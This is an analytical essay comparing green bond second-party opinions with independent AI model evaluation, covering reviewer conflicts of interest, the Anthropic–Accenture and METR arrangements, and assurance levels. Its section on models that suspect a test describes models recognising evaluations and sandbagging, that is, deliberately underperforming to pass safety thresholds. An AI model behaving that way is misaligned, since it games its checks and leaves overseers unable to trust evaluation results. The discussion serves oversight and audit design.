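CICERO, which wrote the first green bond opinion, did not sell credit ratings to issuers. Larger financial groups later bought its review business and other specialist reviewers. Moody's acquired a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, a Paris-based reviewer, in 2019, in a deal Eco-Business understood to be worth about €50 million. Morningstar, an investment research company, bought Sustainalytics in 2020 at a valuation of €170 million. S&P bought CICERO's review business, Shades of Green, in December 2022. Sustainable Fitch, a sister company of Fitch Ratings, the third big credit rating agency,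 and the index provider MSCI both began selling opinions in 2022.

The takeovers made reviewers less dependent on any one fee and gave their parent groups more to sell to each issuer. When the North American Development Bank sold green bonds, Sustainalytics judged its environmental plans and Moody's judged its ability to repay. An issuer can now buy both judgements from S&P. If S&P's environmental analysts turned down an issuer that did so, they could endanger the credit rating contract as well as their own fee.

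The new owners also had less reason than a specialist to stay in the business. Moody's gave up its environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings in 2024 in favour of a partnership with MSCI, which left the future of Vigeo Eiris uncertain, and Sustainalytics stopped selling second-party opinions in early 2026. By the logic of Bolton and colleagues' model, a reviewer that expects to leave a market has less future income to protect. There is no evidence in either case that standards fell before the exit, and both groups still had reputations to protect in their other businesses.

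### Walls between departments

Reviewers that also sell other products to issuers usually separate the staff who write opinions from the staff who sell, and disclose that a conflict may exist. MSCI does both, according to a 2023 brochure for its second-party opinions. A dedicated team writes the opinions, and a favourable one doesn't guarantee the bond a place in an MSCI index. In the small print, MSCI warns that issuers or their affiliates sometimes buy other products from the group, and that such relationships "create potential conflicts of interest". It says it has taken steps to reduce these conflicts and describes those steps in a filing with the American securities regulator.

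The separation from the index business is useful because an issuer might otherwise hope to buy index membership along with its opinion. The general warning is less useful to investors because it discloses only that some issuers are also customers. Someone reading a particular opinion needs to know whether the bond's issuer is a customer and how much it spends.

In 2022, Moody's moved its opinion business from its ESG ratings arm to its credit ratings division. The move was meant to address the conflict of interest that arises when a company scores issuers' sustainability for investors and also sells those issuers favourable opinions. But issuers pay for credit ratings too, so the move brought the opinion writers closer to another conflict.

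Daniel Cash, the academic who accused issuers of shopping for opinions, doubts that walls between analysts and salespeople work. He told Eco-Business that those at credit rating agencies "are easily breached", and that he saw no reason to expect better from opinion providers that nobody regulates, asking "What's the penalty?" Moody's had said that its reorganisation would help it to provide "rigorous, consistent and independent analysis".

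Neither side offered evidence about green bonds. A researcher could test the walls by comparing the opinions given to issuers who buy a lot from the reviewer's group with those given to similar issuers who buy only the opinion. The test would require sales records, which the groups keep private. Until someone runs it, the record of credit ratings is a reason to take Cash seriously, but it doesn't prove that opinion writers have given in to the same pressure.

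### Anthropic pays a business partner

In AI, the clearest example of a reviewer that is paid by the company it reviews and also has other business with it dates from September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its evaluators will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend.

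Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. The announcement doesn't say how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Investors evidently thought the agreement was valuable to Accenture, so Accenture has something to lose if it ends.

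Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its model Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture both by upsetting Anthropic, which pays for the evaluation, and by making it harder to sell a product that Accenture helps deploy.

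Accenture has some protection against this pressure because it could survive the loss of Anthropic's business. It is a very large firm with many other clients, and BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that it made a similar deal with OpenAI a week before its December agreement with Anthropic. But the OpenAI deal also gives Accenture a commercial interest in a competitor of the company it is evaluating, so an unfavourable report might attract suspicion too. Anthropic argues for choosing Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, though that knowledge comes largely from the same commercial work that creates the conflict.

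Anthropic said that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation and, in Stanciuc's account, that pooled or government funding would be better than direct payment but was not yet available. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes one version of pooled funding, a common fund. Anthropic deserves credit for acknowledging that direct payment isn't ideal, but this doesn't reduce the conflict of interest in the meantime. Changing who pays would also remove only part of the conflict, because Accenture would still be helping to sell Claude even if a government paid for the whole evaluation.

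### METR takes no fee

METR faces almost the opposite pressures. It accepts free access and computing credits from developers but no fees, so a developer who dislikes a report can't respond by paying it less. Most of its money comes from donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would also get employee-like access. Six of them received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic defined independence to mean that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

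METR passes the financial part of this test more easily than the operational part, because some of the models it most wants to study are available only inside the companies that build them. Accenture, by contrast, could lose all access to Anthropic's models and remain a large consulting firm.

METR's personal ties to AI companies are also closer. It has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

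| Reviewer | Money from this client | Other business with the client | Personal ties | Need for continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO, until 2022 | A fee, but many clients | Little to sell | Little evidence | Low, with many other issuers to review |
| S&P, since 2022 | A fee, but many clients | Can include credit ratings | Little evidence | Low, for the same reason |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Direct payment | Extensive | Little evidence | Needed for the evaluation work, but not for the rest of the firm |
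| METR at Anthropic | No fee, but free access and credits | None reported | Disclosed | High |

### Gyges's case against METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The newsletter writer SE Gyges attacked the comparison within days. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is "not capable of being a meaningful check on Anthropic". The argument has five premises. Not all of them concern independence, and some are more convincing than others.

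Gyges puts most weight on METR's social ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, as would an accounting firm whose managers had a similar history with the client's managers. Gyges believes that METR would probably have to withdraw by this standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

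In METR's defence, it disclosed the ties itself, and it has published findings unwelcome to developers. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence against the idea that METR only flatters its friends, but it isn't conclusive, because a company may be glad to hear about a vulnerability it can fix. Publishing a finding that delayed a profitable product would be stronger evidence. Gyges's proposed review would cost little compared with METR's budget, and it would replace the argument about friendships with a list of each person's ties and the assessments they stay out of.

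The next premise is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. This objection is about capacity and would apply equally to an assessor with no ties. Auditors also check samples rather than everything, and the March exercise took one person three weeks. But a small team can find a flaw much more easily than it can show that there are no others, so METR's size limits how much reassurance a favourable report can give. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture and SecureBio. That adds people, but they can't vouch for METR's findings.

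Gyges then argues that an organisation accepting free computing credits isn't financially independent. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, and free tokens for research can be worth millions of dollars, though Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell them. This premise seems weaker than the others. METR can't test a model without running it, and it would be odd if assessors had to pay the developers whose claims they check. Credits that support METR's wider research are harder to defend, because a developer could withdraw them without obstructing any particular evaluation. METR could answer much of the objection by publishing the value of the credits it receives from each company and what it uses them for.

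The premise about donors relies on a longer chain of connections. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main source of donations for non-profit work on AI, and its own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but concedes there is no proof.

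Gyges also acknowledges that METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie with Coefficient. A donor two steps removed from METR has no obvious way to reward a favorable report, and some Anthropic shareholders may still want to know whether its models are dangerous. The funding chain matters if METR expects to need the same donors again and believes they would object to a damaging finding, though nobody has shown that they would. Still, "takes no money from AI companies" is a narrower claim than "takes no money from people who profit from AI companies", and readers of METR's reports could easily confuse the two.

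The last premise, which Gyges treats as the least important, is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's staff know that Anthropic can expel them, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisor. This premise probably weakens the comparison with banking more than the other four do, because it holds for any voluntary assessor. Even if METR cut every social tie, hired a thousand people and refused all credits, Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

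Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, which has publicly committed to embedded evaluators, and journalists would notice if six of them left. A developer can apply pressure less visibly by narrowing what evaluators see next time or restricting what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Anthropic later redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, although METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

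Before this arrangement, METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. That supports Gyges against anyone who compares METR with a bank supervisor. But an assessor can inform the public without the power to stop anything. METR's reports are useful if reassuring ones are harder to get for a developer whose models are dangerous. The ties Gyges lists are reasons to be less confident of this, but they don't justify ignoring the reports.

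### What the assessors' own standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, has written rules for cases like these. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. It includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are assessing. Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies online information, examined the standard's provisions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found many gaps in them.

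He illustrates them with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company, and their father considers investing. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave away. The brother also worries that an unfavourable report would mean no job and no further invitations to evaluate.

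Each detail corresponds to a gap that Bak-Coleman says he found in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Separately, he objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

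Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI audits already recommended a cooling-off period for people moving between industry and audit roles in either direction. This would address recent jobs and make a pending offer less tempting. The proposal also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which could extend to donors' holdings. Long cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them at a frontier developer. Future access is a harder problem. An evaluator can worry about not being invited back even if the developer never makes a threat, so there may be nothing to disclose.

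AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. It appeared on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Under its conditions, no frontier AI company may own or govern an embedded evaluator, which would also rule out control by a developer's competitor. Evaluators may not accept payment that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the companies.

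Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, while METR seems to meet every condition. METR is weakest on personal ties, but there the letter's only condition is that evaluators disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. The minimum is therefore easiest to meet for organisations like the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman (2026) had complained in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that these members share staff and funders. For example, one of METR's board members used to be its chief operating officer and was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another AI assessor. This doesn't make the ban on other business a bad rule, but people outside the field should have a say in how strict the rule on personal ties is.

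### Why a cap on revenue from one client is hard to apply

Accountants use numerical thresholds to judge whether an audit firm depends too much on one client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, extra safeguards apply if an audit firm gets more than 15% of its total fees from one listed company for two years running. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the audit. British rules set a limit of 10% for listed companies and 15% for most others.

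Green bond reviewers would rarely come near these limits. A reviewer with 600 opinions of equal price earns less than 0.2% of its opinion fees from each. AI assessors have far fewer possible clients. In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies. An assessor needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%, so a new assessor with two clients can't meet either limit. An assessor paid equally by all eight companies would get 12.5% of its revenue from each, which meets the 15% limit but not the 10% one. If one of the eight paid three times as much as each of the others, it would account for 30%.

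An assessor could get under the cap by selling other services to other customers. Even if Anthropic's $1 billion over five years all went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture would pass easily, but a firm that large and varied is also likely to sell something else to the developer, or to help sell the developer's products. A strict cap could therefore push evaluation work towards firms with more conflicts from other business. Applying the cap to the unit that does the evaluations, in this case Faculty, would better show what the evaluators themselves stand to lose.

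METR would also pass, at 0%, because the rule counts fees and METR charges none. The same calculation could measure its dependence on donors. If the $10 million from RAND was part of the $71 million METR raised in 2026, it made up about 14%. But a percentage of revenue doesn't measure dependence on access, and losing a developer's cooperation could harm an organisation like METR more than losing a grant of that size.

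## What exactly a reviewer attests to

Even a completely independent reviewer can vouch only for the claim it examined, and readers may have a different claim in mind. An investor who sees a favourable opinion on a green bond might conclude that the issuer's plan fits the market's principles, that the projects are good for the environment, or that the issuer as a whole is getting cleaner.

An issuer can have a sound plan and good projects without polluting any less. Suppose a power company owns $1 billion of wind farms and $1 billion of coal plants, all financed with ordinary bonds. It now sells a $1 billion green bond to repay the debt on the wind farms. The plan fits the Green Bond Principles, which allow refinancing, and wind farms are good projects, but the company burns as much coal as before.

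In *Environmental integrity of green bonds*, Shishlov, Nicol and Cochran (2018) listed the disconnect between a green bond and its issuer's overall strategy among the obstacles to a common definition of "green". They wanted green bond reports to assess whether the issuer, and not only the assets the bond financed, was on a path consistent with 2°C of warming.

Most second-party opinions (SPOs) still attest mainly to the plan as it stood on one date. S&P Global Ratings describes its opinions as "point-in-time" analyses in *What are Second Party Opinions?*. Staff at ISS-Corporate told Eco-Business that an SPO is "a picture of the intention" in the framework, valid until the framework changes materially. Issuers can ask Sustainable Fitch to keep an opinion under review, but they don't have to.

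### Motor steel from a coal-based company

In March 2023, Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, sold 50 billion yen of green bonds to pay for equipment that makes electrical steel for the motors of electric and other low-emission cars. Rating and Investment Information (R&I), a Tokyo rating agency, had reviewed the bond framework a month earlier. R&I's *日本製鉄株式会社 グリーンボンド・フレームワーク* (2023) confirmed that the framework fitted the Green Bond Principles, under the clean transport category, and the Japanese environment ministry's guidelines. The ministry paid part of the review's cost, according to Nippon Steel's *Green Bond*.

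R&I also explained how Nippon Steel would measure the environmental benefit. The company would estimate how many cars its steel had gone into and multiply that by the carbon dioxide saved per car. It would publish the total saving every year but keep the quantity of steel confidential, so outsiders couldn't redo the calculation.

Nippon Steel makes most of its iron with coal. It owns 11 of the 19 blast furnaces operating in Japan, according to *Too Little Too Late* (2024), an assessment of the company by the campaign group SteelWatch. R&I did mention the blast furnaces, so Eco-Business was slightly unfair to criticise it for not factoring in the company's continued commitment to coal-based steelmaking. But R&I treated the furnaces as outside the project and only indirectly connected to it. It repeated the company's plan to cut emissions by 30% between 2013 and 2030 and aim for carbon neutrality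 by 2050, and noted that the plan was consistent with a government roadmap for the steel industry, but it didn't judge whether the company was likely to carry it out.

R&I had in effect answered its critics in advance. In its standard notice, which also appears in English in its *NIPPON STEEL CORPORATION 7th, 8th Series Unsecured Straight Bonds (Green Bond)* (September 2023), R&I warns that it gives an opinion only on alignment with the principles at the date of assessment, and that it doesn't independently verify the issuer's information or certify results. In that later review, R&I reported that Nippon Steel had allocated all the money as planned.

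Nippon Steel didn't exaggerate R&I's conclusion either. Its *Notice Regarding Issuance of Green Bond* (2023) told investors that the framework complied with standards for issuing green bonds. SteelWatch's *Nippon Steel's global expansion lacks responsible climate plan* later criticised the company for relining a coal-based blast furnace in the United States, which prolongs the furnace's use. R&I had never said this wouldn't happen, though an investor might well be angry about it.

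### Old solar parks with an excellent grade

Sustainable Fitch went further than R&I by judging the projects as well as the plan. In February 2024 it reviewed a $409 million bond from subsidiaries of Adani Green Energy, the renewable energy company of the Indian conglomerate Adani. Its *Adani Green Energy Limited Restricted Group 1 Second-Party Opinion* (2024) rates the bond's alignment with the Principles "Excellent", the highest of four grades, and describes the solar projects as "environmentally positive".

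The bond would refinance 25 solar projects, with a combined capacity of 930 megawatts, that had all been running for about six or seven years. It would therefore pay for no new panels, although refinancing can free an issuer's money for new projects. Sustainable Fitch noted this and marked that part of the plan down to "Good" because refinancing has less "additionality", meaning that less of the benefit depends on the bond. It also noted that the issuers hadn't committed to an independent check of their reports after the sale, but still graded their reporting "Excellent".

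Some of the reassurance in Sustainable Fitch's opinion came from conversations with the issuers. For example, the framework didn't rule out spending the money on non-renewable power, but the issuers told Sustainable Fitch that they wouldn't. Sustainable Fitch doesn't audit what issuers tell it, but it identified which points came from these conversations, so a careful reader can see where the opinion relies on the issuers' word.

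Climate finance campaigners objected that the banks arranging the bond risked financing the wider Adani group's coal expansion. Eco-Business asked Sustainable Fitch whether it had considered Adani Green's links to the rest of the group. Nneka Chike-Obi, who heads Sustainable Fitch's Asia-Pacific ESG research, didn't answer directly. She replied that the scope of an opinion "is limited to the transaction or framework", in line with ICMA's guidelines, and that information about the issuer is included for context.

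That answer is consistent with the opinion's stated method, and the critics hadn't shown that anything in the opinion was false. But the context it gave was one-sided. Sustainable Fitch praised Adani Green as a pure renewable energy company with an important role in India's energy transition. It noted that the company belonged to the Adani portfolio but didn't mention the portfolio's coal businesses. If a reviewer includes good news about the issuer's wider plans as context, it's hard to see why the limited scope should justify leaving out bad news about related companies.

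### An unticked box

The reviewer's opinion on an earlier Adani bond contained a factual error. In July 2021, Adani Electricity Mumbai, which runs a power grid, sold a $300 million sustainability-linked bond. The issuer of such a bond can spend the money on anything but pays more interest if it misses its targets. The company promised to get 60% of the electricity it buys from renewable sources by mid-2027, up from 3% in 2019, and to cut its emissions relative to earnings by 60% by mid-2029. Missing either target would add 0.15 percentage points to the interest rate.

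These targets concern the company as a whole, so its reviewers had to consider whether the issuer was improving. They divided the work. Mercom India's *Adani Electricity Mumbai Raises $300 Million in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* reported that Vigeo Eiris, owned by Moody's, reviewed the framework, while the British Standards Institution and the company's auditor checked the starting figures. The inspection company DNV later checked progress against the targets in its *Independent Verification Statement*. An investor who heard only that outsiders had checked the bond wouldn't know which reviewer had attested to which claim.

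Vigeo Eiris's opinion listed 17 controversial activities, including coal and fossil fuels, and stated that the company was involved in none of them. In fact, the company owned a 500-megawatt coal-fired power station north of Mumbai. According to Euromoney's *Banks hit by ‘fraud’ complaint to SEC over Adani SLB coal links*, the bond was priced on 15 July after investors placed $2.7 billion of orders. Vigeo Eiris published a corrected opinion six days later, shortly before the sale closed.

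Moody's blamed an "administrative error" and said the analysts had known about the coal, so their view of the bond hadn't changed. Adani's chief financial officer, Jugeshinder Singh, said Vigeo Eiris had made a mistake and corrected it, though he also thought the first version was right. The sale document described the power station, so anyone who read it could have spotted the contradiction, including investors, the reviewer and the ten banks that managed the sale.

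The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a Swedish campaign group, complained to the American securities regulator about the box and about the Carmichael coal mine in Australia, which belonged to Adani Enterprises, another listed company controlled by the Adani family. Vigeo Eiris saw no direct link between the two companies and left the mine out of its review. Singh called the complaint malicious and argued that nobody expects each company in a large group to report on all the others.

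The missing tick was a false statement. Anyone could prove it false by looking at the power station, and Vigeo Eiris could correct it by ticking the box, preferably before investors committed their money. Leaving out the Carmichael mine was a decision about scope, so Vigeo Eiris could have followed its method perfectly and still told investors nothing about the mine. Checking opinions for accuracy would therefore catch the missing tick but not the omission of the mine.

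Andreas Bjørbak Alnæs, an analyst at the Norwegian investment firm Storebrand, told Euromoney that he wouldn't punish a subsidiary for what its parent does, but he thought buyers of a sustainability-linked bond should know about it. This is a reasonable middle position. A reviewer can mention a sister company's coal mine without having to judge the whole group.

There is also a good argument for keeping opinions narrow. Steelmakers and coal-heavy utilities have a lot of emissions to cut, and they might have less reason to fund clean projects if reviewers approved none until the whole company was clean. But narrow opinions cause problems when readers treat them as broad ones. Daniel Cash, a credit ratings scholar, told Eco-Business that institutional investors use SPOs to show regulators and clients that they have done their due diligence. An investor who does this for a bond like Nippon Steel's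 is relying on R&I for a judgement it expressly declined to make.

### What a shade adds to a pass

CICERO developed the Shades of Green scale that S&P now uses. S&P gives light, medium or dark green to financing that fits the Principles. Dark green is for activities that already match a low-carbon future, and light green is for useful near-term steps. Yellow, orange and red are for financing that doesn't fit, with red for activities inconsistent with the climate transition.

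Two frameworks may both pass even if one funds solar parks and the other a modest energy saving in a factory. An investor who sees only the passes can't tell them apart. In the earlier example of goods worth between 0 and 100, buyers who knew only that a good had passed would pay the average, 50. If the certifier sorted the same goods into three equal bands, buyers would pay about 17, 50 and 83. They could also refuse the lowest band, as a fund could decide to buy only dark green bonds, whether or not other investors pay extra for them.

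Readers need to know what a grade measures, because reviewers grade different things. Sustainable Fitch's "Excellent" refers to how rigorous and transparent the bond's structure is, while S&P's shades apply to the activities the bond finances. A project could get a top grade on one scale and a middling one on the other without either reviewer being wrong.

S&P keeps the shade separate from its opinion on whether the financing fits the Principles. In another part of the review, S&P discusses the issuer and comments on whether the financing addresses the issuer's most important sustainability problems. It would be hard to write that part about a steelmaker with 11 blast furnaces without discussing coal. On request, S&P also checks projects against the EU's legal definition of green activities.

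### Four questions about an AI developer

AI assessors also examine several different claims. They may test what one model can do, check a developer's claim about its models, check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, or judge the total risk from everything the developer does.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck of the AI safety organisation Redwood divides this work into generating facts and analysing evidence. METR and the UK AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous abilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, have proposed reviewing whether developers comply with their frameworks, which would also be analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* combines the two and comes closest to a judgement of overall risk, although METR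 deliberately made it hard to compare developers.

Buck thinks the two kinds of work need such different skills that one organisation needn't do both, and expects developers to supply most of the facts in a risk analysis. This would let small organisations assess large companies. But an analyst who can't check the developer's facts is in a similar position to R&I, which relied on what Nippon Steel told it.

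Checking a developer's compliance with its own framework is the closest equivalent of a second-party opinion (SPO), but it supports even weaker conclusions. A single issuer can't change the Green Bond Principles, which ICMA wrote, whereas a developer writes its own framework and may revise it. Suppose a framework requires tests for biological risks before each public release but doesn't mention models that only staff use. An assessor could truthfully report full compliance while the developer's most capable model ran inside the company for months without those tests.

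Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor is right about the part it examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer may have a well-controlled public model but a riskier one in-house. Or it may protect its public service well but its stored models badly, so that a thief could take a model and run it without the safeguards. Parts that are safe alone can also be dangerous together, such as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets access to tools and works unsupervised for hours. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

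### How sure the assessor can be

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit can be relied on. An assurance level describes how confident the assessor can be about something, whereas a grade such as a shade of green describes how good it is. An auditor could therefore conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

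| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months using several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, with staff interviews and decision records | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
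| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

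At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it spent three weeks with a system and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is much weaker than saying the system can't help with them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud. AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor aims to catch a company willing to go to great lengths to cheat.

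Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even AAL-1 would cost at least six times as much as a $50,000 green bond review. An AAL-1 auditor also runs its own tests on the model, whereas R&I and Sustainable Fitch don't verify the information they receive. Most SPOs would probably fall below AAL-1.

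In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, which could provide much of what an auditor needs for AAL-2. But the level depends on what assessors check as well as what they are allowed to see. A two-week test of one model covers only that model, even if the evaluator has a company laptop.

### Assessments that expire

An SPO can remain accurate for years if the issuer keeps to the same framework, and a solar park changes little from month to month. AI developers change their systems much more often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

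A developer can change the system being assessed without releasing a new model. It may let the existing model use a new tool, relax a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or send some users' requests to a different model. An assessor who spent three weeks testing the earlier version may then publish a report on a system that no longer exists, even though the product has the same name.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit specify the model version, safety settings and type of use it covers, and that its conclusions lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor daily changes. It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every small update cancelled the audit, no audit would last, but developers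 left to decide for themselves could call almost any change minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new assessment.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a wind turbine works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

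Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model suspected it was being checked, even without proof that the suspicion improved its behaviour. Tests of ability have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to stay below a safety threshold.

Dangerous models that recognise a test can greatly reduce confidence in a pass. Suppose that 70 of every 100 models are safe and that the test wrongly passes 20% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes is then 92% likely to be safe. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave perfectly, that figure falls to 80%, the same drop as when assessors had too little time.

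More tests of the same kind would barely help. Three passes gave 99.7% confidence when the three reviewers made independent mistakes and the issuer had to publish every result, but they give only 82% if the same half of the dangerous models recognise all three tests.

Auditors can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real work and by keeping the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to use their access to a model's inner workings to look for sandbagging. At AAL-3, auditors would continuously monitor models during their ordinary work, which avoids the problem as long as the models treat the work as real.

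## Whether reviewed issuers did what they promised

A reviewer who examines the right claim can still reach the wrong conclusion. Companies have sold green bonds in large numbers for about a decade, so economists can compare how issuers with and without an outside review behaved after the sale. The best-known study found that reviewed issuers behaved better. Some later studies find no difference, and none of the studies shows that the review itself improved any issuer's conduct.

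### What would count as greenwashing

Greenwashing would be plainest if an issuer spent the money on something other than the promised projects. An issuer might also spend the money as promised, but on projects that do little good. Or it might fund excellent projects while its total emissions stay the same or rise. Most researchers have studied total emissions because commercial databases report them every year, but the Green Bond Principles don't ask issuers to promise to cut them.

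Money is interchangeable, so an issuer can keep its promise without helping the climate. Suppose a utility has $100 million in cash and plans to spend it on a solar park. It then sells a $100 million green bond, builds the solar park with the proceeds and spends the cash on a gas-fired power station. An auditor would trace every dollar of the bond to the solar park. But the utility would have built the solar park anyway, so the bond in effect financed the power station.

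Refinancing causes a similar problem. Some governments have used green bonds largely to refinance past spending, and Bruegel (2021), a Brussels think tank, said this undermines the idea that the bonds encourage extra investment. If a bond refinances a five-year-old wind farm, any climate benefit began before the bond was sold, so a study that compares the issuer's emissions before and after the sale will miss it.

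Most green bonds are also small next to the companies that sell them. *The carbon footprint of green bonds* (Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez, 2025) found that, in a sample of European issuers, the proceeds averaged only 3% of the issuer's size. Growth in the rest of the business can easily outweigh the benefits of projects on that scale. *Green bonds and carbon emissions* (Packer and Ehlers, 2020) concluded that green projects had not necessarily led to low or falling emissions for the whole company, and suggested rating companies on their emissions as well as labelling their bonds.

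### Certified issuers cut their emissions more

In *Corporate green bonds*, the best-known study of what issuers did next, Flammer (2021) compared the emissions of 225 listed companies that had issued green bonds with those of 225 that had issued only ordinary bonds, from 2010 to 2018. She paired companies from the same country and industry with similar size, profitability, debt and environmental ratings. From the second year after its first green bond, the average issuer emitted 13 tonnes less carbon dioxide per $1 million of assets than the comparison predicted, a cut of about 13%.

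Nearly all of the improvement came from companies whose bonds an independent third party had certified. Over the whole period after the sale, their emissions fell by 14.4 tonnes per $1 million of assets. Emissions at companies with uncertified bonds fell by 2.1 tonnes, which could easily be due to chance.

Flammer did not report a test of the difference between certified and uncertified issuers. If the two estimates are independent, her standard errors imply that the difference of 12.3 tonnes is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. The evidence that certified issuers did better is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the two separate results make it look.

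*Green bonds as a tool against climate change?* (Fatica and Panzica, 2020) found a similar pattern among non-financial companies. Green bond issuers reduced the carbon intensity of their assets compared with similar issuers of ordinary bonds, and the reduction was larger for bonds with an external review. It was also larger and lasted longer when the study excluded bonds meant for refinancing. Fatica and Panzica take this as a sign that new projects contributed to the reduction. But companies that refinanced old projects may have made their cuts earlier.

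### Better conduct or better issuers

Reviews could be associated with lower emissions for two reasons. Reviewers may have led issuers to behave better, for example by insisting on stricter project criteria or a proper tracking system. Or companies that already meant to cut their emissions may have been more willing to pay for a review.

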